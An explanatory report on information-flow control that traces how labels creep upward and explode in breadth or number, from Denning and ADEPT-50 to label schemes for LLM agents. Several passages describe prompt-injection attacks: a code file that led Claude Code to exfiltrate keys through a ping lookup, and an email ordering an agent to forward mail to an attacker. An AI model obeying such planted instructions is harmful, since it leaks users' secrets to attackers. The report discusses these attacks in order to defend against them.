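# Label creep and label explosion in information-flow control

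## Labels, joins and checks on information flow

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with where data goes after a program reads it. Such a system labels each piece of data, works out a label for whatever a program makes from that data, and compares labels before anything leaves the system or takes effect outside it. The mathematics goes back to 1976, when Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* treated the secrecy levels of government and military computers as one case of a more general structure. Programming-language researchers took up the idea in the following decades, and in the last few years security researchers have applied it to programs in which a language model reads a person's mail or browses the web for them.

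Two complaints about information-flow control concern its labels, and both problems arise from the rules for combining and comparing them. In label creep, labels become steadily more restrictive during use, until the system blocks useful actions that its owner would allow. In label explosion, labels grow in breadth, number or size until they no longer distinguish one piece of data from another or take too many resources to maintain.

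### What access control leaves open

Most computers protect data by access control, a set of rules about who may open a file or use a function. If a user wants a mail assistant to read their inbox, fetch public web pages, and send mail, the rules allow all three actions. But the rules cannot distinguish a reply to a colleague from a message that copies the user's salary letter to a stranger, because both consist of an allowed read followed by an allowed send.

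*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) notes that access control helps to prevent the release of information but does not control how it spreads afterwards. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) adds that to keep a file confidential by access control alone, its owner would have to give access only to programs that will not leak the contents, and that identifying those programs requires solving the same information-flow problem.

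Information-flow control lets the assistant keep its three abilities and decides whether each message may be sent based on what went into it. Cutting the assistant off from the network would instead block harmless data along with private data. Java did roughly that with code downloaded from remote sites, and Myers and Liskov objected that such a sandbox restricts all data equally. Information-flow control supplements access control rather than replacing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, takes the same position.

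### Labels, tags and the join

A label is a mark on data, or on a running computation, that records who may read it (confidentiality) or how trustworthy it is (integrity). The simplest confidentiality scheme has two labels, L for public and H for secret. Web pages that the mail assistant fetches carry L, and the user's letters carry H. Data may move from L to H, as when the assistant saves a train timetable among the user's private notes, but not from H to L. The notation L ⊑ H means that H is at least as restrictive as L, and so higher in the ordering. The military levels (unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret) form a longer ordering of the same kind.

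Labels can be only partially ordered. Denning considers a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records on individuals. Later writers would call each of these properties a tag, and a label can be a set of tags. The label {medical, financial} ranks above {medical} because data under it may go only to places cleared for both kinds of record. Neither {medical} nor {criminal} ranks above the other. Three tags give eight possible labels, from the empty set to the set of all three.

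Any two labels must have a least label above both, called their join and written ⊔. An ordered set is a lattice if any two elements have a join and a greatest element below both. When labels are sets of tags, the join is the union, so {medical} ⊔ {financial} = {medical, financial}. In the two-level scheme, L ⊔ H = H. Data that a program makes from several sources gets the join of their labels.

Denning argues for this rule in two halves. The first is that the label on a result must be at least as high as the label on each source. Suppose the statement c := a + b could give c a lower label than a. A program could then run the statement with b equal to zero, and c would hold an exact copy of a under a label that lets it flow to places where a may not. Similarly, if the mail assistant writes a digest of the salary letter and the train timetable, the digest can contain the whole letter, word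 for word. If the digest took the timetable's label, L, the send function would release it to anyone. The join is therefore necessary for soundness, the guarantee that no forbidden flow gets past the checks.

The label should also go no higher than the join. If both a and b may flow to some place, a program can copy each of them there and then combine the copies, so a stricter label on the combination would forbid something that the policy already allows by another route. The join is therefore the lowest safe label, assuming the result depends on every source. It does not depend on how much of each source survives, so a digest that mentions only the train times still carries H, and a label that a program computes by joins can stay the same or rise but cannot fall.

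### Sinks

In the model of Myers and Liskov, a program does not leak secret data merely by working on it, whoever wrote the program. Data can leak only at a sink, a point where it leaves or takes effect, such as a sent email, a file write or a payment. Each sink has a label, and a value may pass only if the sink's label is at least as restrictive as the value's. If the assistant tries to mail the digest, labeled H, to an outside address, labeled L, the check blocks the message because H ⊑ L does not hold. The assistant can still save the digest to the user's private notes.

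Such a check is reliable only if the sink's label is accurate. Myers and Liskov give the example of a shared printer, whose label must name everyone who can pick up its output. Sinks are also easy to miss. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but it sends a request to someone else's server, and the address in that request can carry data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which instructions hidden in a code file led the program to read secret keys and then run ping, a command that tests whether a machine is reachable. Many network commands required the user's approval, but ping had been exempted by mistake. Ping looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and the attacker received the keys as part of that name.

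### Trust as a second kind of label

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba observed that integrity is the mirror image of confidentiality. Confidentiality keeps information from going to the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from coming from the wrong sources. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reduces them to two questions, "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?"

The two-level integrity scheme has the labels T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Untrusted data is higher because the order measures restriction. Trusted data may influence anything, while untrusted data may influence only what does not matter much. The join follows the same rule as before, so T ⊔ U = U. If the user types a payment order and the assistant fills in the account number from a web page, the completed order is untrusted, and a payment function that requires T will reject it.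 The direction of the order is a convention. *APPA* (2026), a flow-control design for AI agents, puts suspicious data below trusted data, so mixing the two lowers the label instead of raising it.

Integrity does not mirror confidentiality exactly. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a system can damage integrity with no outsider involved, by computing something wrongly. The label T indicates that data came from a trusted source, not that the data is correct.

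A system that cares about both properties uses pairs of labels and compares them part by part. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, work with this product lattice in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. For the mail assistant it has four labels:

| Label | Example | May go to an outsider? | May decide an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | the user's own request | yes | yes |
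| (T, H) | a salary letter from the payroll office | no | yes |
| (U, L) | a public web page | yes | no |
| (U, H) | a digest of the letter and the page | no | no |

The bottom of the lattice is (T, L) and the top is (U, H). Neither (T, H) nor (U, L) is above the other, because each is stricter in one respect. Their join is (U, H), so the digest is labelled secret because of the letter and untrusted because of the page.

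### Sets of readers

The label H does not distinguish a close colleague from a stranger. A finer scheme labels data with the set of people who may read it. A smaller set is a higher label because it is more restrictive. Public data, with everyone in its set, is at the bottom, and data that nobody may read is at the top. The join of two labels is the intersection of their sets.

Suppose the assistant's user is B. The inbox holds a staffing memo that A, B and C may read, and a budget that B, C and D may read. The assistant writes one digest from the two:

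{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Only B and C may read the digest, because A may not read the budget and D may not read the memo. If the assistant had taken the union of the reader sets instead of their intersection, the check would have let B mail the digest, including the memo's contents, to D. Integrity labels can also be sets, but they list the people who may have written to the data, and their join is the union. The digest's integrity label therefore contains A, B, C and D, since any of them may have contributed to it. Both joins move up their lattices, the first by removing readers and the second by adding possible writers.

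The check at the send function now allows a message only if every recipient is in its set of permitted readers. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile web page can still steer the assistant under this rule. The rule limits the damage, though, because any resulting email can reach only people entitled to read its contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for functions that send data out. It allows a send if all the recipients may read the data, or if the decision to send arose from trusted data alone. The second condition lets B have the assistant forward the digest to an accountant who is in nobody's reader set, because the decision to send came from B. After the assistant has read an untrusted web page, only the first condition can still let a message through.

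The intersection of two sets of permitted readers can be empty. In an example from Myers and Liskov, Bob prepares his tax return with a program that also uses a private database belonging to the firm that made it. Only Bob may read his data, and only the firm may read the database. The program's output, computed from both, therefore has no permitted readers, and Bob cannot see his own tax form until the firm waives its restriction.

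### Flows without copying

So far every flow has been a matter of copying or combining. This is an explicit flow, and two lines are enough for one:

```
note := letter
send(note, stranger)
```

An implicit flow passes information through the choice of which branch or action a program takes. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give this example, where x is a secret that is either 0 or 1:

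```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

At the end y equals x, although no statement copies x into y. The second line sets y to 0 if x is 0, and otherwise stores nothing, so y stays 1. A monitor that inspects assignments as they happen has nothing to inspect on that line when x is 1. Denning and Denning proposed examining the program text before it runs, so that the compiler finds the assignment inside the branch whether or not it executes, and compares the labels of x and y. The mail assistant could leak in the same way if it sent a stranger a greeting only when the salary letter mentioned a pay cut. The greeting contains nothing private, but a stranger who knew this rule could infer the pay cut from its arrival.

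Noninterference is the standard that covers both kinds of flow. A system satisfies it if changes to secret inputs never change anything that a person without access to those inputs can observe. The usual test is to compare two runs that differ only in the secrets. Costa and colleagues judge that, for the mail assistant, noninterference would come down to forbidding any call that writes somewhere public after any call that may have read something secret. They settle for the weaker guarantee of explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the order or choice of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) responds by keeping implicit flows in the guarantee, in a probabilistic form because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. It objects that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, since a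 program can then leak efficiently through its choices.

Ordinary software also breaks noninterference on purpose. *Information Flow Type Systems* (Jia, 2025) points out that a password check has to reveal something about the password, even if only that the last guess was wrong. Declassification is the deliberate, authorised lowering of a confidentiality label, as in the firm's release of Bob's tax form. Endorsement is the integrity counterpart, a deliberate, authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trusted, as when a user reads the operating system's warning about a downloaded program and runs it anyway.

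### Language-model agents

The mail assistant has so far been an ordinary program, but today it is likely to be an LLM agent, a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses actions and reads their results. The actions are tool calls, in which the model writes the name of a function, such as one that reads the inbox, and its arguments. The surrounding program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. The agent's context is all the text the model receives at one step, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier calls. Because instructions and data arrive in the same stream, the model may act on a sentence that was only meant to be read. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent will process. In an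 example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to send their manager a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of the emails contains an order to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker's address. Filters and better-trained models may or may not stop the attack. With labels, the malicious email carries U, as does anything the model produces after reading it, and a send function that requires T rejects the call even if the model follows the injected order.

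## What label creep is and why labels only rise

After the mail assistant reads the malicious email, its context carries U, so the send function rejects the call the attacker wanted. Every later call carries U as well. If the user then types a payment order with the correct account number, the payment function rejects that too, because the model that fills in the call still has the email in its context. The user can no longer pay bills through the assistant, even though the attack failed.

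Label creep requires both a rise in labels and a blocked action that the owner would have allowed. Rising labels do no harm by themselves, so an assistant can read secret letters all day if it doesn't have to send anything afterwards. A blocked action isn't label creep if no label has risen. For example, when the send function blocks a salary letter to a stranger, the letter was already labeled H (high) from the start.

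Sabelfeld and Myers use the term only for the rise in labels. In 2003 they wrote that the "effect of monotonically increasing labels is known as label creep", where "monotonically" means that the labels never go down. They added that results end up with labels too sensitive for their intended use, which makes systems that assign labels while a program runs too restrictive for general use. Their wording suggests that the term was already in use, but they don't say who coined it, and its origin is unclear. They cite Denning's textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982) for the complaint about oversensitive results. The effect itself goes back further, to a computer system of the late 1960s.

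### The high-water mark

*Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) described a machine that people with different clearances could use at the same time from separate terminals. The System Development Corporation had designed it for classified government and military facilities, although the Department of Defense had not yet approved it for classified work. Each file had one of the four military levels and a set of compartments, such as CRYPTO and EYES ONLY. In later terms, the level and compartments were the file's label, and the compartments were tags. At login the user's session, called a job, received the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels, and the compartments that both had. A user with Top Secret clearance at a Secret terminal therefore had a Secret job, which could not open files above Secret.

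New files had no label, and somebody had to choose one. Weissman reports that operations staff feared too many overclassified files, that security officers feared too many underclassified ones, and that many automatic methods of classification were inaccurate. ADEPT-50 did not try to work out what a new file contained. Since users make most new files from existing ones, the system kept a running record for each job and updated it whenever the job opened a file:

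```
level        := max(level, level of the file)
compartments := compartments ∪ compartments of the file
```

Together the two lines compute a join. They appeared seven years before Denning's paper gave the general theory. The system labeled a new file with this record when the job created it, and again when the job closed it, in case the job had opened something more sensitive in between. Weissman called the record the high-water mark, after the bathtub ring that shows how high the water has been.

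He also noted that the method rarely gave a file too low a label but tended to overclassify files that a job created late. If a user reads a Secret report and later writes a lunch invitation in the same job, the invitation is labeled Secret. The design limited this overclassification because the record could not rise above the job's clearance, and because each new job began at the lowest level with no compartments, so a user could clear the record by starting a new job.

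### The shared dictionary

ADEPT-50 applied the high-water mark only to new files and kept the labels of existing files fixed. Denning pointed out that, as Weissman described the system, a job with Top Secret clearance could copy the contents of a Top Secret file into an existing Unclassified one. An obvious repair is to let the labels of existing files rise too, so that whenever a user has several files open, the system relabels them all to the highest level among them.

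Suppose an office under this rule has a shared spelling dictionary labeled Unclassified. Someone opens it while writing a Confidential document, and the dictionary becomes Confidential, because a program with both files open could have copied a sentence from the document into the dictionary. The author of a Secret report looks up a word, and the dictionary becomes Secret. Then an analyst consults it while assembling a Top Secret intelligence briefing, and it becomes Top Secret. Its words have not changed, but the first two writers can no longer open it if they are cleared only for the level of their own documents. Opening it also raises the label of whatever else the reader is working on. If the analyst uses it the next day to check the spelling of a canteen notice, the notice becomes Top Secret.

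Overwriting a Top Secret dictionary with a clean copy may not lower its label. Denning describes a group of mechanisms in which the label on stored data never decreases, even when a program overwrites the data with something less sensitive. She also mentions a design by Jones and Lipton in which overwriting can lower the label on stored data, though the label on the running program still cannot fall.

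Users' clearances have to stay fixed even as the labels on files rise. Otherwise, as Denning notes, an Unclassified user could raise their own clearance by reading Top Secret data. A file whose label keeps rising therefore eventually becomes unreadable to people who used to read it. Denning adds that this lockout can leak information. A program that knows a secret bit can either raise a file's label, hiding it from an uncleared user, or leave the label alone. The user learns the bit by checking whether the file is still visible.

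In system-high operation, every user is cleared for everything on the machine, though they don't necessarily have a need to know all of it, and all data is treated as having the highest level of any data present. An Unclassified timetable on a Secret system-high computer is treated as Secret, and a reliable reviewer must downgrade it before it can go to an Unclassified destination. Labels cannot creep on such a machine because they start at the top. An installation that tracks labels carefully but lets them all creep to the top ends up with the same restrictions, despite the extra work.

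### Why labels do not come down again

The argument that labels only rise has three premises. Combined data takes the join of its sources' labels, and a join is never lower than any of the labels it combines. The third premise is that the system keeps state that a program will read again, such as files, variables or the text of a conversation.

Without stored state, the first two premises would cause little trouble. A program that starts afresh for each task, reads two files, prints one result and stops leaves nothing behind to raise the next task. If the program has label P and a file has label F, a system with persistent state makes these updates:

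```
program reads the file:      P := P ⊔ F
program writes to the file:  F := F ⊔ P
```

Session and file labels can now raise each other. Suppose the mail assistant reads the salary letter on Monday and adds a line to its notes file, so the file becomes H. On Tuesday a new session opens the notes to look up a train time and becomes H before it has done any work. Starting a new job cleared the high-water mark in ADEPT-50, but it does not lower the label of a file that has already become H and that the next job needs.

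The two updates only compute joins of existing labels, so no label can exceed the join of all the labels present at the start. If every file can reach every other through some chain of reads and writes, and the programs keep running, each file's label eventually becomes at least as high as every other's. All the files then carry that same join as their label, which is the system-high condition again.

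It may seem that a program's label could at least fall once the program has finished with a secret. Implicit flows rule this out for a monitor that only watches the program run. Denning gives the following example, which she credits to Fenton. The variable a is secret and the others start as public:

```
b := false
c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose the monitor raises the program's label to H while a branch depends on a secret, labels anything assigned there H, and lowers the program's label when the branch ends. If a is true, the program skips the assignment to c, so c stays false and public, and the last line sets b to true, labeled L. If a is false, the third line sets c to true and labels it H, and the last line does nothing, leaving b false and labeled L. In both runs, b ends up public and equal to a.

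Sabelfeld and Myers describe the remedy of holding the program's label at H for the rest of the run and treating every value it reads from then on as confidential. Printing b in a public place then fails whatever a was. The drawback is that everything the program does after it first tests a secret carries H. A compiler can sometimes avoid this by establishing in advance that a later statement runs regardless of the secret, but a monitor can observe only the current run. Sabelfeld and Myers therefore present label creep as a problem for run-time labelling in particular.

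Even a program label that never falls does not prevent every leak when programs share data. In Denning's example, one program assigns to c, and a second, which runs afterwards with its own label, assigns to b. The second program's label starts low, so the leak returns. When the first program ends, one repair she describes raises the label on every variable that program could have changed through a secret branch, whether or not it did. The variable c is then labeled H in both runs, even the one that never writes to it.

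### How far a label can rise

Denning assumes that the set of labels is finite, as it is in any practical system. A label that can only rise can therefore rise at most as many times as there are steps in the lattice's longest upward path, called its height. With labels made from n tags, there are 2ⁿ possible labels, but a label can rise at most n times because each rise adds at least one tag. ADEPT-50 had four levels and 16 compartments, so its high-water mark could rise at most 19 times, three through the levels and 16 by adding compartments.

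*APPA* proves the corresponding bound for labels that combine a set of permitted readers with a level of trust. Suppose there are N people and k levels of trust. For any label, add the number of permitted readers to the number of trust levels below the current one. This sum is largest, at N + k − 1, when everyone may read the data and the data has the highest trust. Each time the label rises, it loses a reader, drops in trust, or both, so the sum falls by at least one. The sum can't go below zero, so the label can rise at most N + k − 1 times.

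For B's mail assistant, with four people and two levels of trust, the limit is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. A morning's reading might use it up as follows:

| The assistant reads | Label of the source | Context label afterwards | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | | ({A, B, C, D}, T) | 5 |
| the staffing memo | ({A, B, C}, T) | ({A, B, C}, T) | 4 |
| the budget | ({B, C, D}, T) | ({B, C}, T) | 3 |
| a public web page | ({A, B, C, D}, U) | ({B, C}, U) | 2 |
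| another public web page | ({A, B, C, D}, U) | ({B, C}, U) | 2 |
| B's salary letter | ({B}, T) | ({B}, U) | 1 |

Reading the second web page doesn't raise the label, because the label already includes that page's restrictions. The assistant could read public pages for the rest of the day without losing any more options. The bound limits how many times the label can rise, but we can infer little from it about how soon the rises will come. If the assistant had opened the salary letter first, that one read would have removed three readers. The bound also assumes a fixed list of people, and it grows by one with each new colleague.

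A small lattice is worse for the user because a label can rise only a few times before it reaches the top, where it is most restrictive. The four-label scheme, which pairs trusted or untrusted (T or U) with low or high confidentiality (L or H), allows only two rises, so one web page and one private letter are enough to take the assistant's label to the top. In a lattice with many readers and trust levels, the same material may leave the label some distance below the top.

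Once a sink check has failed because of the context's label, reading more data cannot make it pass. Suppose the context has label L, the sink has label S, and L ⊑ S does not hold. After more reading, the context has some label L′ with L ⊑ L′. If L′ ⊑ S held, L ⊑ S would also hold by transitivity, contradicting the failed check. In the table, A drops out of the permitted readers when the assistant opens the budget. Later reads only intersect the set of permitted readers with other sets, which cannot put A back.

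The result depends on the sink's requirement staying the same. If the recipient is a mailing list and A leaves it, a message that failed the check earlier may pass with the same label. An agent can also meet some other requirements after first failing them. For example, if a company requires an agent to log a clearance ticket before mailing contract terms to a client, an agent that skipped this step can log the ticket and try again. The agent can't fix a failed label check itself. Someone with authority has to approve the call, or a trusted component has to replace the data with a less restricted version.

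So the order in which an assistant does its tasks can affect whether it finishes them all. Suppose B asks it to summarise the salary letter privately and to send A a routine notice about office hours. Both tasks succeed if it sends the notice first, but if it opens the letter first, the notice fails the check even though its text is the same.

### When a rise deserves the name

Sabelfeld and Myers define label creep as labels rising and never falling. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) uses the term more narrowly, for variables that may end up with labels that are "too high". A correct rise that is never reversed therefore counts as creep under the first definition but not the second. Whether a rise is a fault depends on why it happened.

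Sometimes the result depends on everything in its label. If the assistant's digest quotes the staffing memo, the budget and the salary letter, only B may read all three, so only B should read the digest. Bob's tax form is a similar case. Its label, which permitted no readers, was accurate, and only the firm could decide to release it. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes a way for users to make such decisions about their own information without a central authority. The dispute in these cases is about the policy or who may grant an exception to it, so calling them creep wrongly suggests a defect in the tracking.

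Over-tainting occurs when a label contains restrictions from data that had no influence on the result. In a small example from Buiras and colleagues, the system keeps one label for everything a computation has in scope. After the computation reads a secret, it cannot write the number 42 to a public channel, even if it would have written 42 whatever the secret was. The dictionary is a similar case, because nobody had copied anything into it. The word "creep" fits over-tainting best, because the label keeps rising while the data that people want to use has not become more sensitive. Over-tainting also happens in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) found more creep under stricter tracking.

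The line between real dependence and over-tainting is less clear than the examples suggest. A monitor that observes the program write 42 cannot determine whether another value of the secret would have led it to write 43, or nothing. In one case from the JavaScript study, an attacker can influence whether a program calls eval, a function that runs text as code, but cannot influence the text. The study counts an alarm about that call as false. Under noninterference the alarm would be correct, since the attacker affects what the program does. The same label can therefore be excessive under explicit secrecy and accurate under noninterference.

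Accumulation can also be the purpose of a policy. Brewer and Nash set out the Chinese Wall model in 1989 for firms whose analysts advise competing companies. An analyst may at first open any client's files. After reading one bank's files, the analyst may not open a rival bank's, though an oil company's files remain available. In terms of labels, the analyst collects a tag for each company whose files they read, and the policy forbids any label that contains the tags of two competitors. This label restricts what the analyst may read next, whereas the dictionary's label restricted who could read the dictionary. If the analyst's label dropped back overnight, the analyst could study one bank on Monday and its rival on Tuesday, which the policy is meant to prevent. The firm chose this loss of options in advance, so "creep" is the wrong word for it. The word would fit if the analyst had opened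 one bank's folder by mistake, learned nothing from it, and still lost access to the rival's files.

### The same rise in integrity labels

Integrity labels creep in the same way. A program that has read untrusted data produces untrusted results, other programs read those results, and with enough shared state everything becomes untrusted. Biba's ordering puts trusted data at the top, and the corresponding rule is called low-water mark. A program may read data less trusted than itself, but its level then drops to that of the data. This report puts restrictive labels at the top, so the same change is a rise from T to U.

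A shared address book can cause creep the way the dictionary does. If the assistant saves a supplier's phone number from a web page, the address book becomes untrusted. Any session that later reads the address book becomes untrusted too, even if it only looks up the user's sister's number. The payment function then rejects an order that the user typed in full. Integrity creep therefore stops the assistant from acting on the user's behalf, whereas confidentiality creep limits what it can tell people.

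In the two-level scheme, the integrity label can rise only once, from T to U, and one web page or email from outside may cause that rise. A label that lists possible writers rises more slowly, because each new source adds a few names, and a function can still accept data as long as it trusts everyone on the list.

Here too, labels rise for different reasons. U is the correct label for a payment order whose account number came from a web page. If the number came from the user and the page was a weather forecast, the model may have ignored the forecast, and U is probably too high. A software company that signs a release only if every component has passed review wants a single unreviewed file to make the whole release untrusted, so its policy intends U to spread.

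## What label explosion means

Label explosion refers to the labels that a system ends up with, whereas label creep refers to how a label moves. Writers use "label explosion" for two different conditions. In one, nearly every item carries nearly every tag, so the labels can no longer be used to tell items apart. In the other, labels become so numerous or so long that storing them, comparing them or writing rules for them is impractical.

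### Labels that cover everything

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term for labels that become too broad. It calls label explosion a well-known problem in which every piece of data is labeled "everything", which defeats the purpose of tracking. It attributes this to the rule that a language model's output must take the union of its inputs' labels. Suppose the mail assistant uses the tags mail, payroll, calendar and web, and keeps a notes file for each of the user's projects. After a few weeks of reading from all four sources, every notes file may carry all four tags. The notes on the garden then have the same label as the notes on salaries, so a rule about payroll data treats them alike.

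*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) uses "taint explosion" for a similar failure in tools that follow data through a processor's individual instructions. A program finds much of its working data through the stack pointer, a register that holds an address in the running function's memory. If the tool marks the stack pointer as secret by mistake, the mark can spread to whatever the program reads through it. A single error can cause this, whereas the assistant's notes filled up with tags through weeks of ordinary creep.

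### Labels that are too many or too long

The second meaning of label explosion concerns the number of possible labels, which is 2ⁿ for n tags. Ten tags allow 1,024 labels, and 20 allow more than a million. A service with one tag for each of 1,000 users has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labels, a number with 302 digits. Precise tags are also easy to add. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. Such an agent would gain a tag with every new site it visited.

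In some designs, the number of possible labels grows even faster with the number of people. *A Theory of Information-Flow Labels*, by Montagu, Pierce and colleagues, compares many label designs and notes that the more complex ones use sets of sets of people, or logical formulas. Three people form 8 sets, which can form up to 256 sets of sets. Ten people can form up to 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of sets.

These totals overstate the practical problem, because a system only has to store the labels that occur. Each join produces at most one new label, so after a million joins a server has at most a million more labels than it started with, however large the lattice is. The number of tags matters more, because the maximum label size and the worst-case comparison time both grow with it.

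The work of writing policy also grows with the number of tags. If a system has 1,000 ungrouped tags and 20 sinks, someone has to make 20,000 decisions about which data may go where. For a policy about pairs of tags, like the Chinese Wall rule against reading two competitors' files, there are 499,500 pairs to consider.

Creep and this second kind of explosion can occur separately. An office with only the labels L and H can have severe creep through a shared file such as the spelling dictionary, but its labels cannot become too many or too long, because there are only two and one bit can store either. A photo service with ten million customers, one tag for each, and no feature that combines different customers' photos must keep ten million labels, even though no label ever rises and every customer can open their own photos.

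Breadth is harder to separate from creep. Once every file in the two-level office is H, its labels distinguish nothing, and either name fits.

"Explosion" can also refer to copies of a program. *Secure Multi-Execution in Android* (Chakraborty, Hammer and Bugiel, 2019) uses "taint explosion" to describe how Weir, the system in *Practical DIFC Enforcement on Android* (Nadkarni, Andow and colleagues), starts a new process of an app for each differently labeled call.

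### One log file and 1,000 users

Both kinds of explosion can come from the same file. Suppose a web server has 1,000 users, tags each user's data with that user's own tag (u1 to u1000), and writes a line to a shared log for every request. If the log has one label for the whole file, that label is the join of everything written there:

```
after user 1's first request:      {u1}
after user 2's first request:      {u1, u2}
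after everyone's first request:    {u1, u2, ..., u1000}
```

A user may read only data that carries no tags other than their own. Once the log records a second user's request, no user may read any of it, including the line about their own request. The other 998 tags lengthen the label but don't restrict users any further. An administrator with clearance for all 1,000 tags can read the log until user 1,001 makes a request, and then someone has to extend the clearance.

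If the server reads the log even once to count the day's visits, its label gains all 1,000 tags, and its next reply to any user fails the check.

The same policy gives a very short label if it is written as a set of permitted readers. The log starts with {user 1} and drops to the empty set at the second line, because {user 1} ∩ {user 2} = ∅. The label stays short, but it is already at the top of the lattice. The tag version at least records whose data the file contains, which would help anyone deciding whether to release it.

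The server could instead label each line separately, so that every line carries one tag and its user can still read it. But this takes more storage. A label with one bit for each of the 1,000 possible tags takes 125 bytes. For a million lines of 100 bytes each, the log itself would take 100 megabytes and the labels another 125.

### How systems store labels

A row of bits like this, called a bit vector, has the same size whether the label is narrow or broad. A system can also store a list of the tags present, or give each combination of tags a number and keep the combinations in a shared table. For the 1,000-user server, with 8 bytes for each list entry and 2 bytes for each number, the sizes are:

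| Storage | Label on one user's line | Label on the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| Bit vector | 125 bytes | 125 bytes |
| List of tags | 8 bytes | 8,000 bytes |
| Number in a shared table | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |

The last row leaves out the table, which has to hold or compute the combinations.

TaintDroid, an extension of Android, tracks private data such as the user's location and address book through apps and records when the data leaves the phone. Enck and colleagues store each variable's label beside it as a bit vector, with one bit for each of 32 possible tags. Combining two labels then takes a single 32-bit operation, and keeping each label next to its variable makes it quick to find. Registers in Android's interpreter are also 32 bits wide, so each one needs as much space for its label as for its contents. With 1,000 tags, the label would be about 31 times the size of the contents.

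Enck and colleagues also save effort by giving each message between two apps a single label that combines the tags of everything in it. When the receiving app reads the message into its variables, they take that label. A greeting sent in the same message as the phone's location therefore arrives with the location tag. The whole tracking system slowed a computation-heavy benchmark by about 32%, a figure that includes much more than label storage.

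DataFlowSanitizer, a tool in the LLVM compiler project that tracks labels through running programs, has used two of these methods, one after the other. LLVM's *DataFlowSanitizer Design Document* describes a design in which each byte of the program's memory had a two-byte number as its label, and the tool found the join of two labels by looking up the pair in a table. Two bytes can represent 65,536 numbers, so a table with a two-byte entry for every pair needs 8 gigabytes. The design reserved that much of the program's address space for the table, although a program need not fill the space it reserves.

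Numbering labels works well for a program that has many tags but rarely combines them. The 1,000-user server would use 1,000 numbers for its users, and the growing log would need another 999 for its successive labels. If the server also made a shared document for every pair of users, it would need 499,500 numbers for those documents and would run out. Just 16 tags can form 65,536 different labels.

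The later version supports at most eight tags, and LLVM's stated reason is low processor and code-size overhead. Each tag is one bit (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128), and the tool combines labels by combining their bits, without a table. A label takes one byte in LLVM's newer memory layout, half as much as before. One byte holds all 256 combinations of eight tags, so the tool can no longer run out of labels, but it also can no longer give the server's ninth user a separate tag.

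Asbestos, a research operating system whose labels Montagu and colleagues also analyse, represents each label as a list. Each entry pairs a 61-bit compartment identifier with one of five levels, and a default level at the end applies to every compartment not listed. An administrator's clearance with a high default would therefore cover user 1,001 without an edit. A web server that used these labels to keep its users' data apart needed about 1.5 pages of memory per user, or about 6 megabytes for 1,000 users with 4-kilobyte pages. That is the total memory used to isolate the users, and labels account for only part of it.

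How often a system compares labels matters as much as their size. A processor that handles 64 bits at a time can compare two 1,000-bit labels in about 16 steps. Those steps add a negligible delay before the mail assistant sends an email, but they would greatly slow a program that had to run them for every instruction.

### Small fixed vocabularies

The usual way to keep labels few and short is to choose a small set of tags in advance and allow no others. The 1,000-user server could replace its user tags with a single tag, "customer data". The log's label would then fit in one bit, however many users there were. But the check at the sink could no longer distinguish pages with user 17's data from pages with user 18's, so it would have to let both reach user 17 or neither.

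Chakraborty and colleagues base their labels on the permissions that Android apps request. Android classifies permissions as "normal" if they protect data that it considers harmless, and "dangerous" if they protect private data such as location. Their system, Ariel, has only two labels: a high one that covers both groups and a low one that means no permissions. Ariel runs one copy of an app for each label and controls which messages each copy may receive and send.

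With so few labels, Ariel decides by the type of message and ignores its content. It treats requests to other apps' screens as high and requests to their background services as low. In one of the paper's two case studies, an app contains an advertising library that might steal data. Ariel confines the library to a low process, but it also blocks every request from the main app to a background service. It would block a request to pause music just as it would block one that leaked the address book, and it has no declassification to allow exceptions.

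Chakraborty and colleagues argue that Ariel avoids "policy explosion" even with a finer lattice, because Android has a limited number of permissions. That is true if the labels form a short chain of sensitivity levels. If each permission became a tag, ten permissions would allow 1,024 labels and up to 1,024 copies of each app. They acknowledge elsewhere that every added level requires another running copy.

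*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses seven labels to protect systems in which several LLM agents divide up a task. These are tags in the sense used so far, because one item can carry several of them. Two mark protected sources (sensitive data and credentials). Four mark risky actions (sending data outside, running code, running something with special privileges, and destructive writes). The last marks input that tries to override the system's instructions. Dai and colleagues chose a compact set, and it stays the same length however many users or websites the agents deal with. This works as a remedy for label explosion, although they do not present it as one.

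The seven tags do not record whose data an item contains, so two colleagues' salary letters both count simply as sensitive. SafeFlow's release rules determine who may receive them, allowing a risky action only if the task needs it and its target is authorised. When the record of authorised targets is incomplete, SafeFlow can hold back a harmless email. The set of tags is also fixed during a run. If the language model that assigns tags returns an unlisted one, SafeFlow rejects the output and holds any related risky action until it has a registered tag and evidence for release.

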